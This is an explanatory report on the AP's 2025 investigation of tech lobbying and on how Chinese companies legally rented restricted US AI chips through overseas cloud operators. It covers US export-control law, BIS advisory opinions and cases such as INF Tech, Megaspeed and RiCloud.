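# The AP investigation of tech lobbying and China's rental of restricted US AI chips

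## What the Associated Press reported

The United States has restricted the sale of its most powerful artificial intelligence chips to China since October 2022, but for years afterwards Chinese companies could still legally rent them over the internet. On 29 October 2025 the Associated Press (AP), a US news agency, published an investigation that opened with this gap. Burke, Kang and Tau (2025) reported in *The U.S. keeps warning about China's surveillance tech threat* that lawmakers had tried four times since September 2024 to close it, and that the proposals had set off a burst of activity by more than 100 lobbyists from technology companies and their trade associations. All four attempts failed, the latest in September 2025.

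It is easy to read more into this than the reporters wrote. Their phrase for the lobbyists is "trying to weigh in", and their evidence for it is a set of disclosure reports, the quarterly filings in which lobbyists name their client, the issues and bills they worked on, and a total sum of money. The next paragraph of the story begins with the words "The result", which nudges the reader to join the lobbying to the failures, and a little further on Burke and colleagues write that Congress's reluctance to act reflects the wealth and power of the industry. But they cite no meeting, vote or dropped amendment that a lobbyist brought about in any of the four cases, and they do not list the four. The trade news site Broadband Breakfast reprinted the text as Associated Press' *U.S. Government Helped U.S. Firms Sell Tech Used for Surveillance in China* (2025) and put a line above it to the effect that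 tech companies had "successfully lobbied" against restrictions. That line is missing from the version in Fortune, and it claims more than the article beneath it supports. (The same reprint has a dateline of 2029, a misprint.)

Garance Burke, Dake Kang and Byron Tau wrote the investigation. Burke covers artificial intelligence and government accountability from San Francisco, Kang covers Chinese politics and technology from Beijing, and Tau covers national security from Washington. They filed dozens of open-records requests, read lobbying disclosures and hundreds of pages of congressional testimony, and held dozens of interviews with politicians, former federal officials, and business executives from China and the United States. They also used Chinese procurement bids, company marketing material and archived government web pages.

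### Chips, cloud services and export controls

An AI model like the one behind a chatbot is a very large collection of numbers. Developers train the model by running enormous quantities of text or images through it and adjusting the numbers slightly after each batch. Answering a user's question with the finished model involves the same sort of arithmetic but takes far less computation. Ordinary processors are too slow for either job at scale, so developers use graphics processors (GPUs), which perform thousands of multiplications at once, and wire many of them together to work on a single model.

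In this report, an advanced AI chip is a processor so powerful at training or running large models that US rules require a licence to send it to China. Two of the best known are the A100 and the newer H100, both from the American company Nvidia. The A100 has been restricted since October 2022, according to the *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that tracks illicit trade. The controls also cover the networking hardware that links chips together, since fast links increase the computing power a buyer gets from them.

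Export controls require government permission to send certain goods, software and technology out of the country or transfer them abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its detailed rules are in the Export Administration Regulations. A company must apply to BIS for a licence to ship a listed chip to China, and BIS can refuse. The government has sometimes loosened its restrictions. In August 2025, President Trump announced a deal that let Nvidia and its rival AMD sell some advanced chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue.

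A cloud provider owns buildings full of servers and sells the use of them over the internet. Amazon Web Services (AWS) is the largest provider, and Microsoft's service is called Azure. Customers of either can buy file storage, software that sorts through large bodies of data, or access to an AI model that somebody else has trained, usually at a price per token (a fragment of text, often a short word or part of one). They can also rent whole servers with AI chips inside and use them to train their own models. Remote access to advanced AI chips, or chip rental, means this last kind of purchase, in which the customer uses chips that the provider keeps.

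Reuters' *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud, rivals to access US chips, AI* explained in August 2024 that buying cloud access to restricted US chips broke no US rule, because the rules covered only the export or transfer of commodities, software or technology. In May 2026, the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, still described renting the chips as perfectly legal, even from a data centre inside the United States. A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 has since restricted much of the practice, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

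### How a bill passes, or doesn't

No such rule existed when the AP published its story. The lawmakers who wanted one were trying to get it through Congress, where a proposal can stall at many stages.

A member of the House or Senate introduces a bill, which then goes to the committee that handles its subject. For export controls, that is the Foreign Affairs Committee in the House and the Banking Committee in the Senate. Most bills get no further, since a committee's chair largely decides what it votes on. If the committee approves the bill, the full chamber can take it up. The House needs a simple majority, or two thirds under a faster procedure reserved for bills with broad support. The Senate can pass a bill quickly if no senator objects, but a single objection forces supporters to find floor time and, usually, 60 of 100 votes to end debate. Both chambers must pass the same text before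 it goes to the president. Unfinished bills lapse every two years, when a new Congress begins.

The Remote Access Security Act of 2024 would have given the Commerce Department power over remote access. It passed the House, as the Carnegie Endowment noted, but never became law.

A second route is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defence bill. Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades, so members try to attach measures to it that might not survive alone. The House and the Senate each write a version, and negotiators then settle on one text. If a measure appears in only one version, they can drop it without a separate vote. This can make it hard to find out why a proposal failed, because there may be no roll call to consult and no member who has to explain the decision in public.

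### The larger story

The cloud finding takes up the first few sentences of the AP article and one later passage. The article's main, broader claim is that the US government, across five Republican and Democratic administrations, repeatedly allowed and even helped American firms to sell technology to Chinese police, government agencies and surveillance companies, while warning about national security and human rights. In an investigation the month before, the Associated Press (2025) found that American companies had largely designed and built China's surveillance state.

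The series won a Pulitzer Prize in May 2026. The Pulitzer Prizes (2026) commended it as a global investigation of mass surveillance tools, and the citation includes nothing about chips or cloud rental. AP's own report of the award, which Newsday carried, lists the October story among the "other stories" in the three-year project. The prize is evidence of the quality of the reporting as a whole, but it doesn't show how far readers can rely on the sentence about 100 lobbyists.

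The claim that the US government helped rests mostly on the government's own documents. Burke and colleagues found archived pages from the US Commercial Service, the Commerce Department's export promotion arm, which introduced American vendors to Chinese security agencies for more than a decade. In 2004 the service invited American firms to show their products at a Chinese security exposition. In 2007 the Commerce Department ran a webinar on selling to the Chinese security market and charged $35 a person. In 2010 the US ambassador led a trade mission to Xinjiang, where the authorities had arrested thousands of Uyghurs after unrest the year before. A 2015 State Department draft proposed joint research with China on "smart cities", including urban security. The Commerce Department was therefore promoting a trade that its own agency, BIS, had the power to restrict.

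The AP story also describes an older loophole alongside the cloud one. After the Chinese government killed hundreds and possibly thousands of people in the Tiananmen protests of 1989, the United States restricted exports of "crime control and detection" equipment to Chinese police. The restrictions largely stopped sales of restraints, helmets, shields and batons, but did little about newer technology. US regulators warned sex shops against shipping novelty gold handcuffs to China while broadly permitting sales of routers, servers and software to the police. Fingerprint recognition systems were explicitly restricted, but firms could still sell equipment to process, store and compare fingerprints. Lawmakers introduced bills to close the gap in 2006, 2007, 2009, 2011 and 2013, but all failed. Representative Chris Smith, a New Jersey Republican, introduced the Global Online Freedom Act in 2006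 with bipartisan support. Trade associations and dozens of companies stepped up their lobbying against it, arguing that the computers, servers and routers they sold in China were the same as those they sold everywhere else.

The earlier bills resemble the cloud proposals. In each case, a control covers a list of things, the technology moves to something off the list, lawmakers propose a bill, and it fails after companies object. Smith and Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, told AP that money was partly to blame. "Money talks," Smith said of the earlier bills, and Wyden said the companies had "a big wallet" in common. Burke and colleagues add that technology and telecom companies and their associations spent hundreds of millions of dollars over two decades on lobbyists who listed key bills on China trade "among other issues". That total also covers lobbying on those other issues.

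Smith and Wyden have long experience of Congress, but Smith also sponsored a bill that lost, and the same article describes failures with more ordinary causes. In 2008 the Commerce Department asked for comment on controlling biometric devices and security systems, but ran out of time before the next administration arrived. Kevin Wolf, who ran export controls at Commerce under President Obama, began drafting a rule on surveillance equipment in early 2016, but his colleagues told him it was too complicated, and it failed. Wolf told AP that mass surveillance relies on cameras and software that are nearly always used harmlessly, and that a ban on every camera able to read a face would "blow up international trade". He now advises industry on compliance, which may influence his view, but it is still difficult to decide which equipment to restrict. Commerce tried again in 2024 with an updated version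 of his draft, but that proposal also stalled. The US Chamber of Commerce, the largest business lobby, had objected that companies would lose customers who posed no security or human rights concern.

By 2025 the government also had a financial interest in the chip industry. Besides its 15% share of Nvidia's and AMD's sales, it took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in August, worth around $11 billion. Intel told AP that the government's ownership was passive, with no board seat or right to information. Nvidia said that keeping American computing out of commercial markets only helped foreign competitors, and that it neither makes surveillance systems nor works with police in China. AMD, the White House, and the Commerce and State departments did not respond. Nvidia's quoted remarks are about selling chips, not renting them.

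### The cloud examples

Burke and colleagues report, with examples, that Chinese companies that cannot buy cutting-edge chips can use Azure or AWS cloud services overseas to train their AI models.

SDIC Contech, a state-owned technology company that works with AI, sought access to big data analytics services from AWS and Azure, according to procurement bids. The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, a government-backed research body that works on encryption and other sensitive technologies, sought $280,000 worth of Azure OpenAI services, which provide OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud. Dahua and Hikvision, China's two largest surveillance companies, both use AWS to offer networked surveillance outside China, according to marketing material on their websites. The United States sanctioned both companies in 2019 over human rights abuses in Xinjiang. Hikvision also advertised that customers could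 run its HikCentral video platform on Azure. Microsoft and AWS both advertise storage for surveillance footage to Chinese customers.

Microsoft denied that it provided services to Hikvision or worked with it to provide services to others. OpenAI said it was subject to Microsoft's policies on Azure and did not support access to its services from China. AWS did not respond on the record to questions about the loophole.

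These examples don't support the point well. SDIC Contech wanted analytics. The Shanghai institute wanted the output of models that OpenAI had already trained, and a customer like that sends in text and gets text back, with no control over the chips. Hikvision's case is mostly hosting and storage. *HikCentral Connect*, a Hikvision brochure for a related product, describes a way for shops, offices and warehouses to watch their cameras through a phone or browser, and mentions that the data is stored in S3, Amazon's file storage service. A company can do that without an advanced AI chip. The software can also search footage for people and vehicles, but that is very different from training a large model. There may be good reasons to object to all of these sales, especially those to sanctioned companies, but they differ from the practice that the four proposals were meant to stop. Also, "sought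 access" does not mean that a purchase went through.

OpenAI can decline to serve China, as its reply says, while its models reach Chinese customers through another company. Ford and Hawkins's *Microsoft makes big AI inroads in China by selling OpenAI models*, published by Bloomberg in June 2026, reported that Microsoft sets its own policy on selling the models there. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, was on course to spend more than $1 billion a year on Microsoft's AI and cloud services, largely to use OpenAI's models. Under its agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft keeps the models out of data centres in China, and customers reach them over the internet from places such as Singapore. This business is far bigger than a $280,000 tender would suggest, and Ford and Hawkins describe most of it as the sale of finished models.

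Chip rental in the strict sense does happen, and Reuters published better examples in August 2024, more than a year before the AP story. It reviewed more than 50 Chinese tender documents and found at least 11 state-linked entities that had sought restricted American technology or cloud services. An accompanying list separates the buyers of AI models from the buyers of computing power on particular chips. Shenzhen University spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) on an AWS account, bought through a Chinese intermediary, that gave it access to servers with A100 and H100 chips. A research institute of the University of Science and Technology of China, in Suzhou, sought 500 servers with eight A100s each, or 4,000 chips in all. A company in Hefei won that contract, but Reuters could not find out whose cloud it used.

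Tenders are limited evidence of chip use, even when they name the chip. A vocational college in Fujian province paid 85,000 yuan for an AWS account that, according to the tender, offered access to clusters of more than 4,000 A100s. AWS said nearly all of the money was for skills training and the few cloud services the college bought used none of the restricted chips.

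## How Chinese companies rent American AI chips

It takes several companies, usually in more than one country, to rent an advanced AI chip to a customer in China. Nvidia sells chips to server makers such as Dell, Supermicro and the Californian company Aivres. A cloud operator or telecom company buys the servers and puts them in a data centre. Some operators own the building, while others own only the servers and pay a landlord for floor space, power and cooling. The customer signs a contract with the operator or with a reseller, such as the Chinese intermediary through which Shenzhen University accessed Amazon's servers.

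Small customers typically pay by the hour, but a company that needs thousands of chips may reserve them for years. Chinese customers have booked much of the new computing capacity in South-East Asia on contracts of five to seven years, according to Tan's (2026) Carnegie Endowment article, *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*. Contracts that long cover most of a chip's useful life, so an operator has good reason to find a customer before ordering the servers.

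### Training a model from a distance

The operator gives the customer's engineers a login, which they use over an encrypted connection from their office in, say, Shanghai. They first copy their training data into storage near the chips. Fifteen trillion tokens of text, a plausible amount for a large model, take up about 60 terabytes, which a fast line (10 gigabits a second) can move in about 13 hours. The engineers then start a program that divides the work among the chips and runs for weeks or months. The chips exchange enormous amounts of data with one another, but it stays inside the data centre. The engineers need only a small amount of data to see how the training is going, so their distance from the chips hardly matters.

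When the model is finished, the customer downloads it. A model of a trillion numbers at two bytes each takes up two terabytes and can be sent over the same line in under half an hour. The chips stay where they are, and the operator can rent them to somebody else the next day. The customer can run the model on whatever hardware it has in China, including Chinese chips. An operator can cut off a customer, and a government may be able to make it do so, but neither can take back a model that the customer has already downloaded.

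The operator knows who signed the contract, who pays and how hard the chips are working, but it usually doesn't look at what they are computing. Cloud providers generally say they don't monitor customers' work, partly for privacy, although Tan notes that they have the technical means to do so. A customer can also hide its identity behind an anonymous shell company, hide its location with a virtual private network, or split one training run across several data centres so that no single operator sees its full size.

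### Where the chips are and who owns them

The best evidence of large-scale rental comes from data centres outside China and the United States. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in South-East Asia, according to Tan. Local or regional firms operate some of the data centres there. American cloud companies also run data centres in the region, and the largest are investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand.

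The US government has reason to care whether the company renting out the chips is American or Indonesian, even if the customer doesn't. American courts and regulators can reach an American company wherever its servers are. The government's leverage over an Indonesian telecom company comes mostly from the chips that company still wants to buy.

Chinese companies could also rent chips inside the United States. Tan thinks this probably happens but has much less information about it. His explanation is that Chinese companies prefer to rent in other countries because US agencies can collect intelligence more easily inside the United States, where surveillance law lets them obtain foreigners' data from American cloud providers. That is plausible, but the lack of evidence could simply mean that American providers don't publish their customer lists.

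A Chinese group can also own the company that buys the chips. If that company operates in the United States, its purchase from Nvidia is a domestic sale, not an export, even if the parent is in Shenzhen. The subsidiary can then use the chips itself, rent them out or, subject to the export rules, resell them abroad, so the buyer's ownership doesn't show who ends up using them.

Smuggling differs from all of these arrangements because the chips themselves enter China without a licence. This is a crime, and no operator can cut off the recipient's access to the chips. Axios' *DOJ* (2025) reports that in Operation Gatekeeper, US authorities seized more than $50 million worth of graphics processors bound for China and other restricted places. The Department of Justice's *US Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* announced a case in which Florida prosecutors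 accused four people over exports of AI technology between September 2023 and November 2025. Under the second Trump administration, prosecutors have charged 17 defendants in six investigations with smuggling chips worth billions of dollars in total, according to a statement from the Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department.

Outsiders cannot always tell how a Chinese firm obtained its computing power. Bloomberg reported in November 2026 that Aperia Cloud Services, an Nvidia partner in Singapore, had bought Dell servers that Chinese government filings later linked to a Shanghai AI firm. According to EconoTimes' *Chinese Filings Link Nvidia Partner's Dell Servers to Shanghai AI Firm* (2026), Bloomberg did not say how the equipment was acquired. The servers contained H800s, chips that Nvidia made for the Chinese market and could legally ship there until October 2023, so the legality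 of any transfer depends partly on its date.

### INF Tech: one rental from end to end

In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal traced one rental from the chip maker, Nvidia, to the user, INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health. INF Tech gained access to about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips, which President Trump had ruled out selling to China.

Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, which builds servers in Silicon Valley. Aivres sold 32 racks of GB200 chips to the Indonesian telecom company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for around $100 million. The Journal's sources said Indosat bought the racks after securing INF Tech as a customer, according to PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia*. INF Tech then used the chips remotely from China.

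A standard GB200 rack holds 72 Blackwell chips, so 32 racks hold 2,304. Indosat paid about $3.1 million a rack, or some $43,000 a chip including the surrounding hardware. INF Tech's rent would be separate from this equipment price.

PC Gamer also wrote that the racks "made their way to China", but by the Journal's account they were in Indonesia and a company in China used them. Lawyers considered the arrangement completely legal, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, although some people worried that blacklisted companies could do the same. The blacklist is the Commerce Department's Entity List, which names organisations that American firms may not supply without a licence.

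Tan judges that INF Tech's 2,300 chips are enough to fine-tune, or adjust, an existing frontier model, but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. That is probably true for the largest models of 2026, but a company with that many Blackwell chips could still train a serious, though not leading, model from scratch. The Chinese developer DeepSeek said it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, which are considerably weaker than Blackwell chips.

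### Kimi K3 and the government's review

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model whose benchmark results were close to those of OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest systems. A senior White House official then posted a message accusing Moonshot of obtaining Nvidia's best hardware illegally and of also using the same kind of chips remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. Stanciuc (2026), drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, writes in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that the official had not coordinated the post with the Commerce Department.

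A few days after the post, the enforcement arm of BIS began to review how Chinese AI firms use Nvidia hardware abroad. Its staff started one list of countries with black markets that move restricted chips into China, which is ordinary enforcement work, and another of countries where Chinese firms used the chips remotely. The second list was unusual because remote use was legal at the time.

The official's accusation has the same two parts. If Moonshot bought restricted chips and brought them into China without a licence, somebody broke the law. If it rented them from an operator in Thailand, that was probably legal, unless the operator had obtained the chips by deception. The official named no supplier, and the benchmark scores can't settle the matter because they don't show which chips a developer trained on or where those chips were.

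Stanciuc nevertheless writes that Kimi K3 showed Chinese firms could still reach Blackwell chips legally. Deals like INF Tech's are much better evidence for that, because a good model doesn't show which chips its developer used. By the summer of 2026, a Chinese developer could have been using rented, smuggled or Chinese-made chips, or some mixture. Trump had also cleared exports to China of the H200, an older Nvidia chip that his own officials said smugglers were moving.

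### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International, a data centre company in Singapore, became the best-known name in the trade in November 2026. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026), a story for the American broadcaster NPR, reported that Megaspeed was suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to US chips. Selling such access did not in itself break US export rules before 19 November 2026. The criminal investigation concerns possible export control violations, which would depend on how Megaspeed got its chips and where they went.

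In their joint statement of 17 November, the Justice and Commerce departments gave a timeline of the investigation. Commerce officials noticed suspicious activity while monitoring for diverted chips, and opened an investigation in 2024. In May 2025 they asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The next month Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean law enforcement to check how it was using the equipment. They interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in the criminal investigation. Neither department gave details of the suspected violations.

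An Nvidia shareholder has sued chief executive Jensen Huang and other officers and directors over statements related to Megaspeed.

The relationship raises the question of whether Nvidia gave Megaspeed favourable treatment, which can't be determined from the official timeline. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed about 17 months before the scandal broke, which counts somewhat in Nvidia's favour, but only after investigators had asked for its records.

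Hours after Nvidia reinstated Huang, the Commerce Department moved to put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List. Suppliers now need a licence to send them anything covered by US export rules, and officials will review applications with a presumption of denial. BIS cited a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips to unauthorised users. It did not allege that a diversion had taken place, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) stressed, and it did not identify any diverted chips. The article found no report of criminal charges against Megaspeed.

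Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it follows all applicable US and local laws on shipping advanced technology, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). It has also said Alice Huang left in August 2025, that it has hired outside lawyers for an internal inquiry, and that no verifiable evidence supports the press reports about its business. Singapore is investigating too. Its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said he did not want companies to take advantage of the country to get around American controls.

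Reuters reported that another of the listed companies, Apex Enterprise Solutions in Singapore, is a subsidiary of Alibaba, though BIS did not name a parent in the listing. Alibaba said that Apex had never diverted chips subject to US restrictions and that it would use every legal avenue to protect its rights. Its denial leaves open how much computing power Alibaba rents. Radar Digital's *US adds Alibaba unit and Megaspeed to Entity List* (2026) mentions prepayments of billions of dollars linked to AI computing rentals. Such prepayments would fit the pattern of the INF Tech deal, in which the tenant was in place before the hardware, but they aren't evidence that chips went to China.

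### The Chinese-owned buyers in California

Two days after the Megaspeed listing, CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) reported that at least two American customers of Nvidia had Chinese owners. C4ADS, a nonprofit that tracks illicit trade, did the analysis at the network's request.

RiCloud AI runs data centres from San Jose. Its parent, Yuxing InfoTech Investment Holdings, is based in Shenzhen and listed in Hong Kong. RiCloud became an Nvidia partner in December 2025, about ten weeks after it was incorporated, and later rose to "preferred" status, which brings priority access to chips, software and technical support. Nvidia counts its sales to RiCloud as domestic. According to Faisal (2026), who retold the network's findings in *CBS Investigation*, Yuxing's chief executive has a degree in national defence mobilisation from a university run by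 the Chinese military. The degree is weak evidence of how the company uses its chips.

In 2026 RiCloud agreed to lease 300 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips for $120 million to Agencia Comercial Spirits, a Taiwanese company previously known for importing whisky. The lessee had made a profit of only $609,000 the year before, according to Deutscher's *Report sheds light on China ties of some US-based Nvidia partners* (2026). At the usual eight chips to a server, the lease covers about 2,400 chips, slightly more than INF Tech had. It is reasonable to ask who would really use them, but the reports don't identify a Chinese user. Kommersant's *CBS* (2026) reports that US authorities have not accused RiCloud or Yuxing of any violation.

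The other company is Aivres, which sold the racks to Indosat. It used to share a name with Inspur, a Chinese server maker, but changed its name after the United States put Inspur on the Entity List in March 2023 over alleged work on military supercomputers. Aivres itself is not on the list, and it holds Nvidia's highest partner rank.

Deutscher calls the company a subsidiary of Inspur, while the Journal reported that Inspur owned a third of its parent company. The size of the stake could matter legally. In 2025 the US government extended its restrictions to companies majority-owned by a listed Chinese firm, then suspended the change under a one-year truce with Beijing. A one-third stake alone would not have triggered the extended restrictions.

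Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to South-East Asia between April 2024 and February 2026, according to trade records that the New York Times analysed and CBS cited. About $3 billion of that was computers with Blackwell chips. Kommersant reported that the recipients were Megaspeed and Aolani, two companies in Malaysia that provide AI cloud services to Chinese companies including Alibaba. Nvidia decided to stop selling to Megaspeed in the middle of this period, but the published totals don't show how much each recipient got before and after that decision.

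Federal investigators have looked into the exports, according to the OECD's *Chinese Tech Giant Circumvents U.S. AI Chip Export Controls via U.S. Subsidiary* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident database. CBS did not accuse Nvidia of wrongdoing. It claimed that Chinese ownership gave China "potential access" to the chips, which is about the most the ownership records can establish.

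The investigation also covered Topmost, a company with reported links to a California businessman whom prosecutors have charged with smuggling chips to China. Topmost's website describes it as an authorised reseller for 2CRSi, a server maker and Nvidia partner. In October 2026, 2CRSi disclosed that it had received a grand jury subpoena about a client and said it had reported the client to the authorities itself. These allegations concern smuggling, unlike the questions about RiCloud's ownership.

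### How much computing power Chinese firms rent

Most of the available figures cover single deals or single suppliers. The largest rental is Tencent's, which reporters uncovered in December 2025. The Chinese internet company agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, Tan writes. That is more than six times as many chips as INF Tech had. The price works out to $80,000 per chip, nearly double what Indosat paid for its hardware, but the two prices are only loosely comparable because a rental price also has to cover electricity, buildings, staff and profit over the length of the contract.

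As a rough estimate from the Aivres trade records, $3 billion would buy about 69,000 Blackwell chips at the price Indosat paid. The real number could be well above or below that, because prices vary with the model and the size of the order. Customs records give a shipment's value and destination but not who later uses the chips, so the estimate doesn't show how many of them Chinese tenants used. It also leaves out every other server builder that supplies the region.

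These numbers can't simply be added together, because the exports may include servers behind a rental that another newspaper reported separately. A contract for 15,000 chips is also a promise of capacity, and the tenant may get the chips late or leave some of them idle. The Chinese tenders that Reuters reviewed in 2024 have a similar weakness. Tan offers no estimate for rental inside the United States.

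In early November 2026, Nvidia imposed a 51% non-Chinese quota on its cloud partners abroad, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026). The quota suggests that Chinese customers made up, or might soon make up, around half the business at some of these partners. Chips were also getting scarcer for Chinese buyers on the black market, where a rack of B300s cost as much as $2.8 million.

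The market's reaction to the Commerce Department's rule later that month is another indirect sign that operators had ordered a lot of hardware for Chinese tenants. According to Deutscher, CNBC reported that companies had put an "unusually high" number of Nvidia chips up for sale, including thousands of B300s. The sellers had apparently meant them for data centres that Chinese firms use. Nvidia also told manufacturers to stop shipping servers with its chips to four South-East Asian countries, though it was unclear whether the halt was temporary. The number of chips for sale doesn't show how many others were already running for Chinese tenants.

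## Why export law did not cover rental

Operators could sign these contracts openly because US export law applies to items that cross a border or change use or user. The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) and the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover the export, reexport and in-country transfer of "items". Under the U.S. Code's *§ 4801. Definitions*, an item is a commodity, software or technology. Exporting an item means sending it out of the United States in any manner, and reexporting it means sending it from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change in its end use or end user within a foreign country.

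Computing power doesn't fit the definition of an item. It doesn't count as "technology", which in the statute means information needed to develop, produce or use an item, such as a chip design or a repair manual. A customer in Shanghai who rents a chip in Indonesia receives the results of a computation, while the chip stays in Indonesia.

The statute leaves some room to argue that rental is an export. It says that "export" *includes* two kinds of act, which suggests there could be others. The matching regulation, BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), also counts transferring control of certain spacecraft to a foreign person as an export, even if the craft is in orbit and nothing is shipped, but it has no such clause for computers.

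### The advisory opinions on cloud computing

BIS took a position on cloud computing well before AI chips became a concern. In October 2008 a company asked how the rules applied to firms that let customers run programs on the firms' machines over the internet. BIS (2009) replied with an advisory opinion, a letter that interprets the rules for one set of facts. BIS said that providing computing capacity was a service outside the EAR, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

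It followed that a cloud provider was not exporting when a customer abroad downloaded the results of a computation, and that it had no duty to ask about a customer's nationality. But the provider would be exporting if it sent the customer controlled software or an unpublished technical manual. It also needed a licence if it knew that its service would directly help someone build missiles or chemical or biological weapons.

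A second opinion, in January 2011, dealt with cloud companies whose foreign IT staff might see customers' controlled data. Giving a foreign national in the United States access to controlled technology normally counts as a "deemed export". BIS repeated that computing capacity "is not subject to the EAR", as quoted by the software trade association BSA (2023). It concluded that a provider who was not an exporter "would not be making a 'deemed export'" either. The lawyer Clif Burns objected in Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) that the deemed export rule is meant to cover people who aren't exporters in the ordinary sense. He seems right, but his objection concerns access to technical data, not the treatment of computing as a service. In 2014, BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* extended the reasoning to software that customers use online without downloading.

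A large industry came to rely on these letters, although BIS wrote them about rather different facts. The company in 2008 said that it couldn't see what its customers ran and that its system spread work over many machines, so nobody could tell which customer was using which computer. INF Tech's deal involved 32 known racks that Indosat reportedly bought after finding the tenant. BIS had warned in 2009 that different facts could mean different obligations.

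The 2009 letter also shows that BIS already restricted remote use of some exported computers. These went abroad under a licence exception that barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using them, in person or over a network. BIS said the restriction still applied if the buyer used such a computer to provide a service, but it exempted clouds in which individual machines couldn't be told apart. So the agency thought it could limit remote access as a condition of exporting a computer, even though it had no control over the access itself.

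### One rental contract against the rules

INF Tech's rental in Indonesia is a good test case because the companies involved are known. Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres inside the United States, so that sale was not an export. Aivres then exported them to Indosat, but chips sent to an Indonesian company generally needed no licence at the time. BIS added a licence requirement for such exports in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster.

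The export would have needed a licence if INF Tech had bought the racks itself and put them in the same building. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the company is somewhere else, according to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). The rule depended on the recipient's nationality, and INF Tech's didn't count because it never received any chips.

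The next possible violation was releasing controlled technology. Indosat presumably had to tell INF Tech's engineers how to log in and start a job, but operating instructions alone do not count as controlled "use" technology. According to Export Law Blog's *BIS Considers Imposing Export Controls on Remote Access*, BIS took the position in 2004 that a person must receive the information for all six of these activities: operating, installing, maintaining, repairing, overhauling and refurbishing the item. A tenant has no reason to learn how to refurbish a server, so rental would not normally meet this test.

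The Entity List wouldn't have stopped the rental either, even if INF Tech had been on it. CSET's *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud*, a 2023 analysis from a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that such controls cover goods, software and technology but not cloud services. A listed firm could therefore rent a chip it was forbidden to buy, as long as it received no controlled software or technology in the process. Treasury sanctions, by contrast, can block services as well as goods.

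The remaining rules, on knowing support, do apply to services. They cover "US persons", meaning American citizens and permanent residents anywhere, American companies, and anyone in the United States. Since January 2021 they have needed a licence to support foreign military-intelligence agencies as well as weapons programmes. Indosat is not a US person, though an American on its staff would be. INF Tech said it was working on finance and health, and nobody has reported evidence that Indosat or its suppliers knew of a military-intelligence use. "Knowledge" in these rules includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier can't avoid liability by choosing not to investigate. But "military intelligence" is a narrow category. CSET's second post on the subject gives the Intelligence Bureau of the Chinese military's Joint Staff Department as an example, which is very different from a start-up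 that sells software to banks.

If the racks had been in California, no chips would have been exported. As a US person, the American operator would have been directly subject to the rules on knowing support, but an ordinary commercial rental would still have been legal.

### What the executive branch tried

In October 2023 BIS tightened its limits on chip sales, but Covington's *U.S. Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023) noted that the new rule put no restrictions on cloud providers. BIS instead asked for comments on what further regulation might be needed for customers who used a cloud provider to develop large AI models "with potential capabilities of concern", how a provider would recognise such a customer, and whether compliance was feasible. BIS could have acted without asking, because ECRA exempts it from the usual duty to publish a draft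 and take comments before making a rule.

The answers came by January 2024, after BIS had extended the deadline. The trade association SIIA said in its *Comment of the Software & Information Industry Association to interim final rule* (2024) that providers can't see customers' work, that customers encrypt their content, and that a demand for details of a model "would likely yield no responsive information". It wanted any reporting duty to fall on the customer. This is a good objection to a rule that depends on what customers are building, but a much weaker one to a rule that depends on how many chips they rent, because the provider needs that number to bill them. BSA asked BIS to reaffirm its cloud opinions and opposed a ban covering a whole country, but accepted that limits might be justified for military users and companies on the Entity List.

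BIS didn't require a licence for remote use of the chips. According to Tan, the Biden administration chose not to issue specific, enforceable rules on it.

Later that January, the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring American cloud providers to identify their foreign customers. Providers and their foreign resellers would have had to run a "Customer Identification Program" and keep records, according to a law firm's summary copied on Longterm Wiki. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers' AI training runs. In a second comment, SIIA (2024) said these reports would include the customer's name, address, telephone number and means of payment. The association argued that the Stored Communications Act, a privacy law, prohibits cloud companies from handing over such records without legal process.

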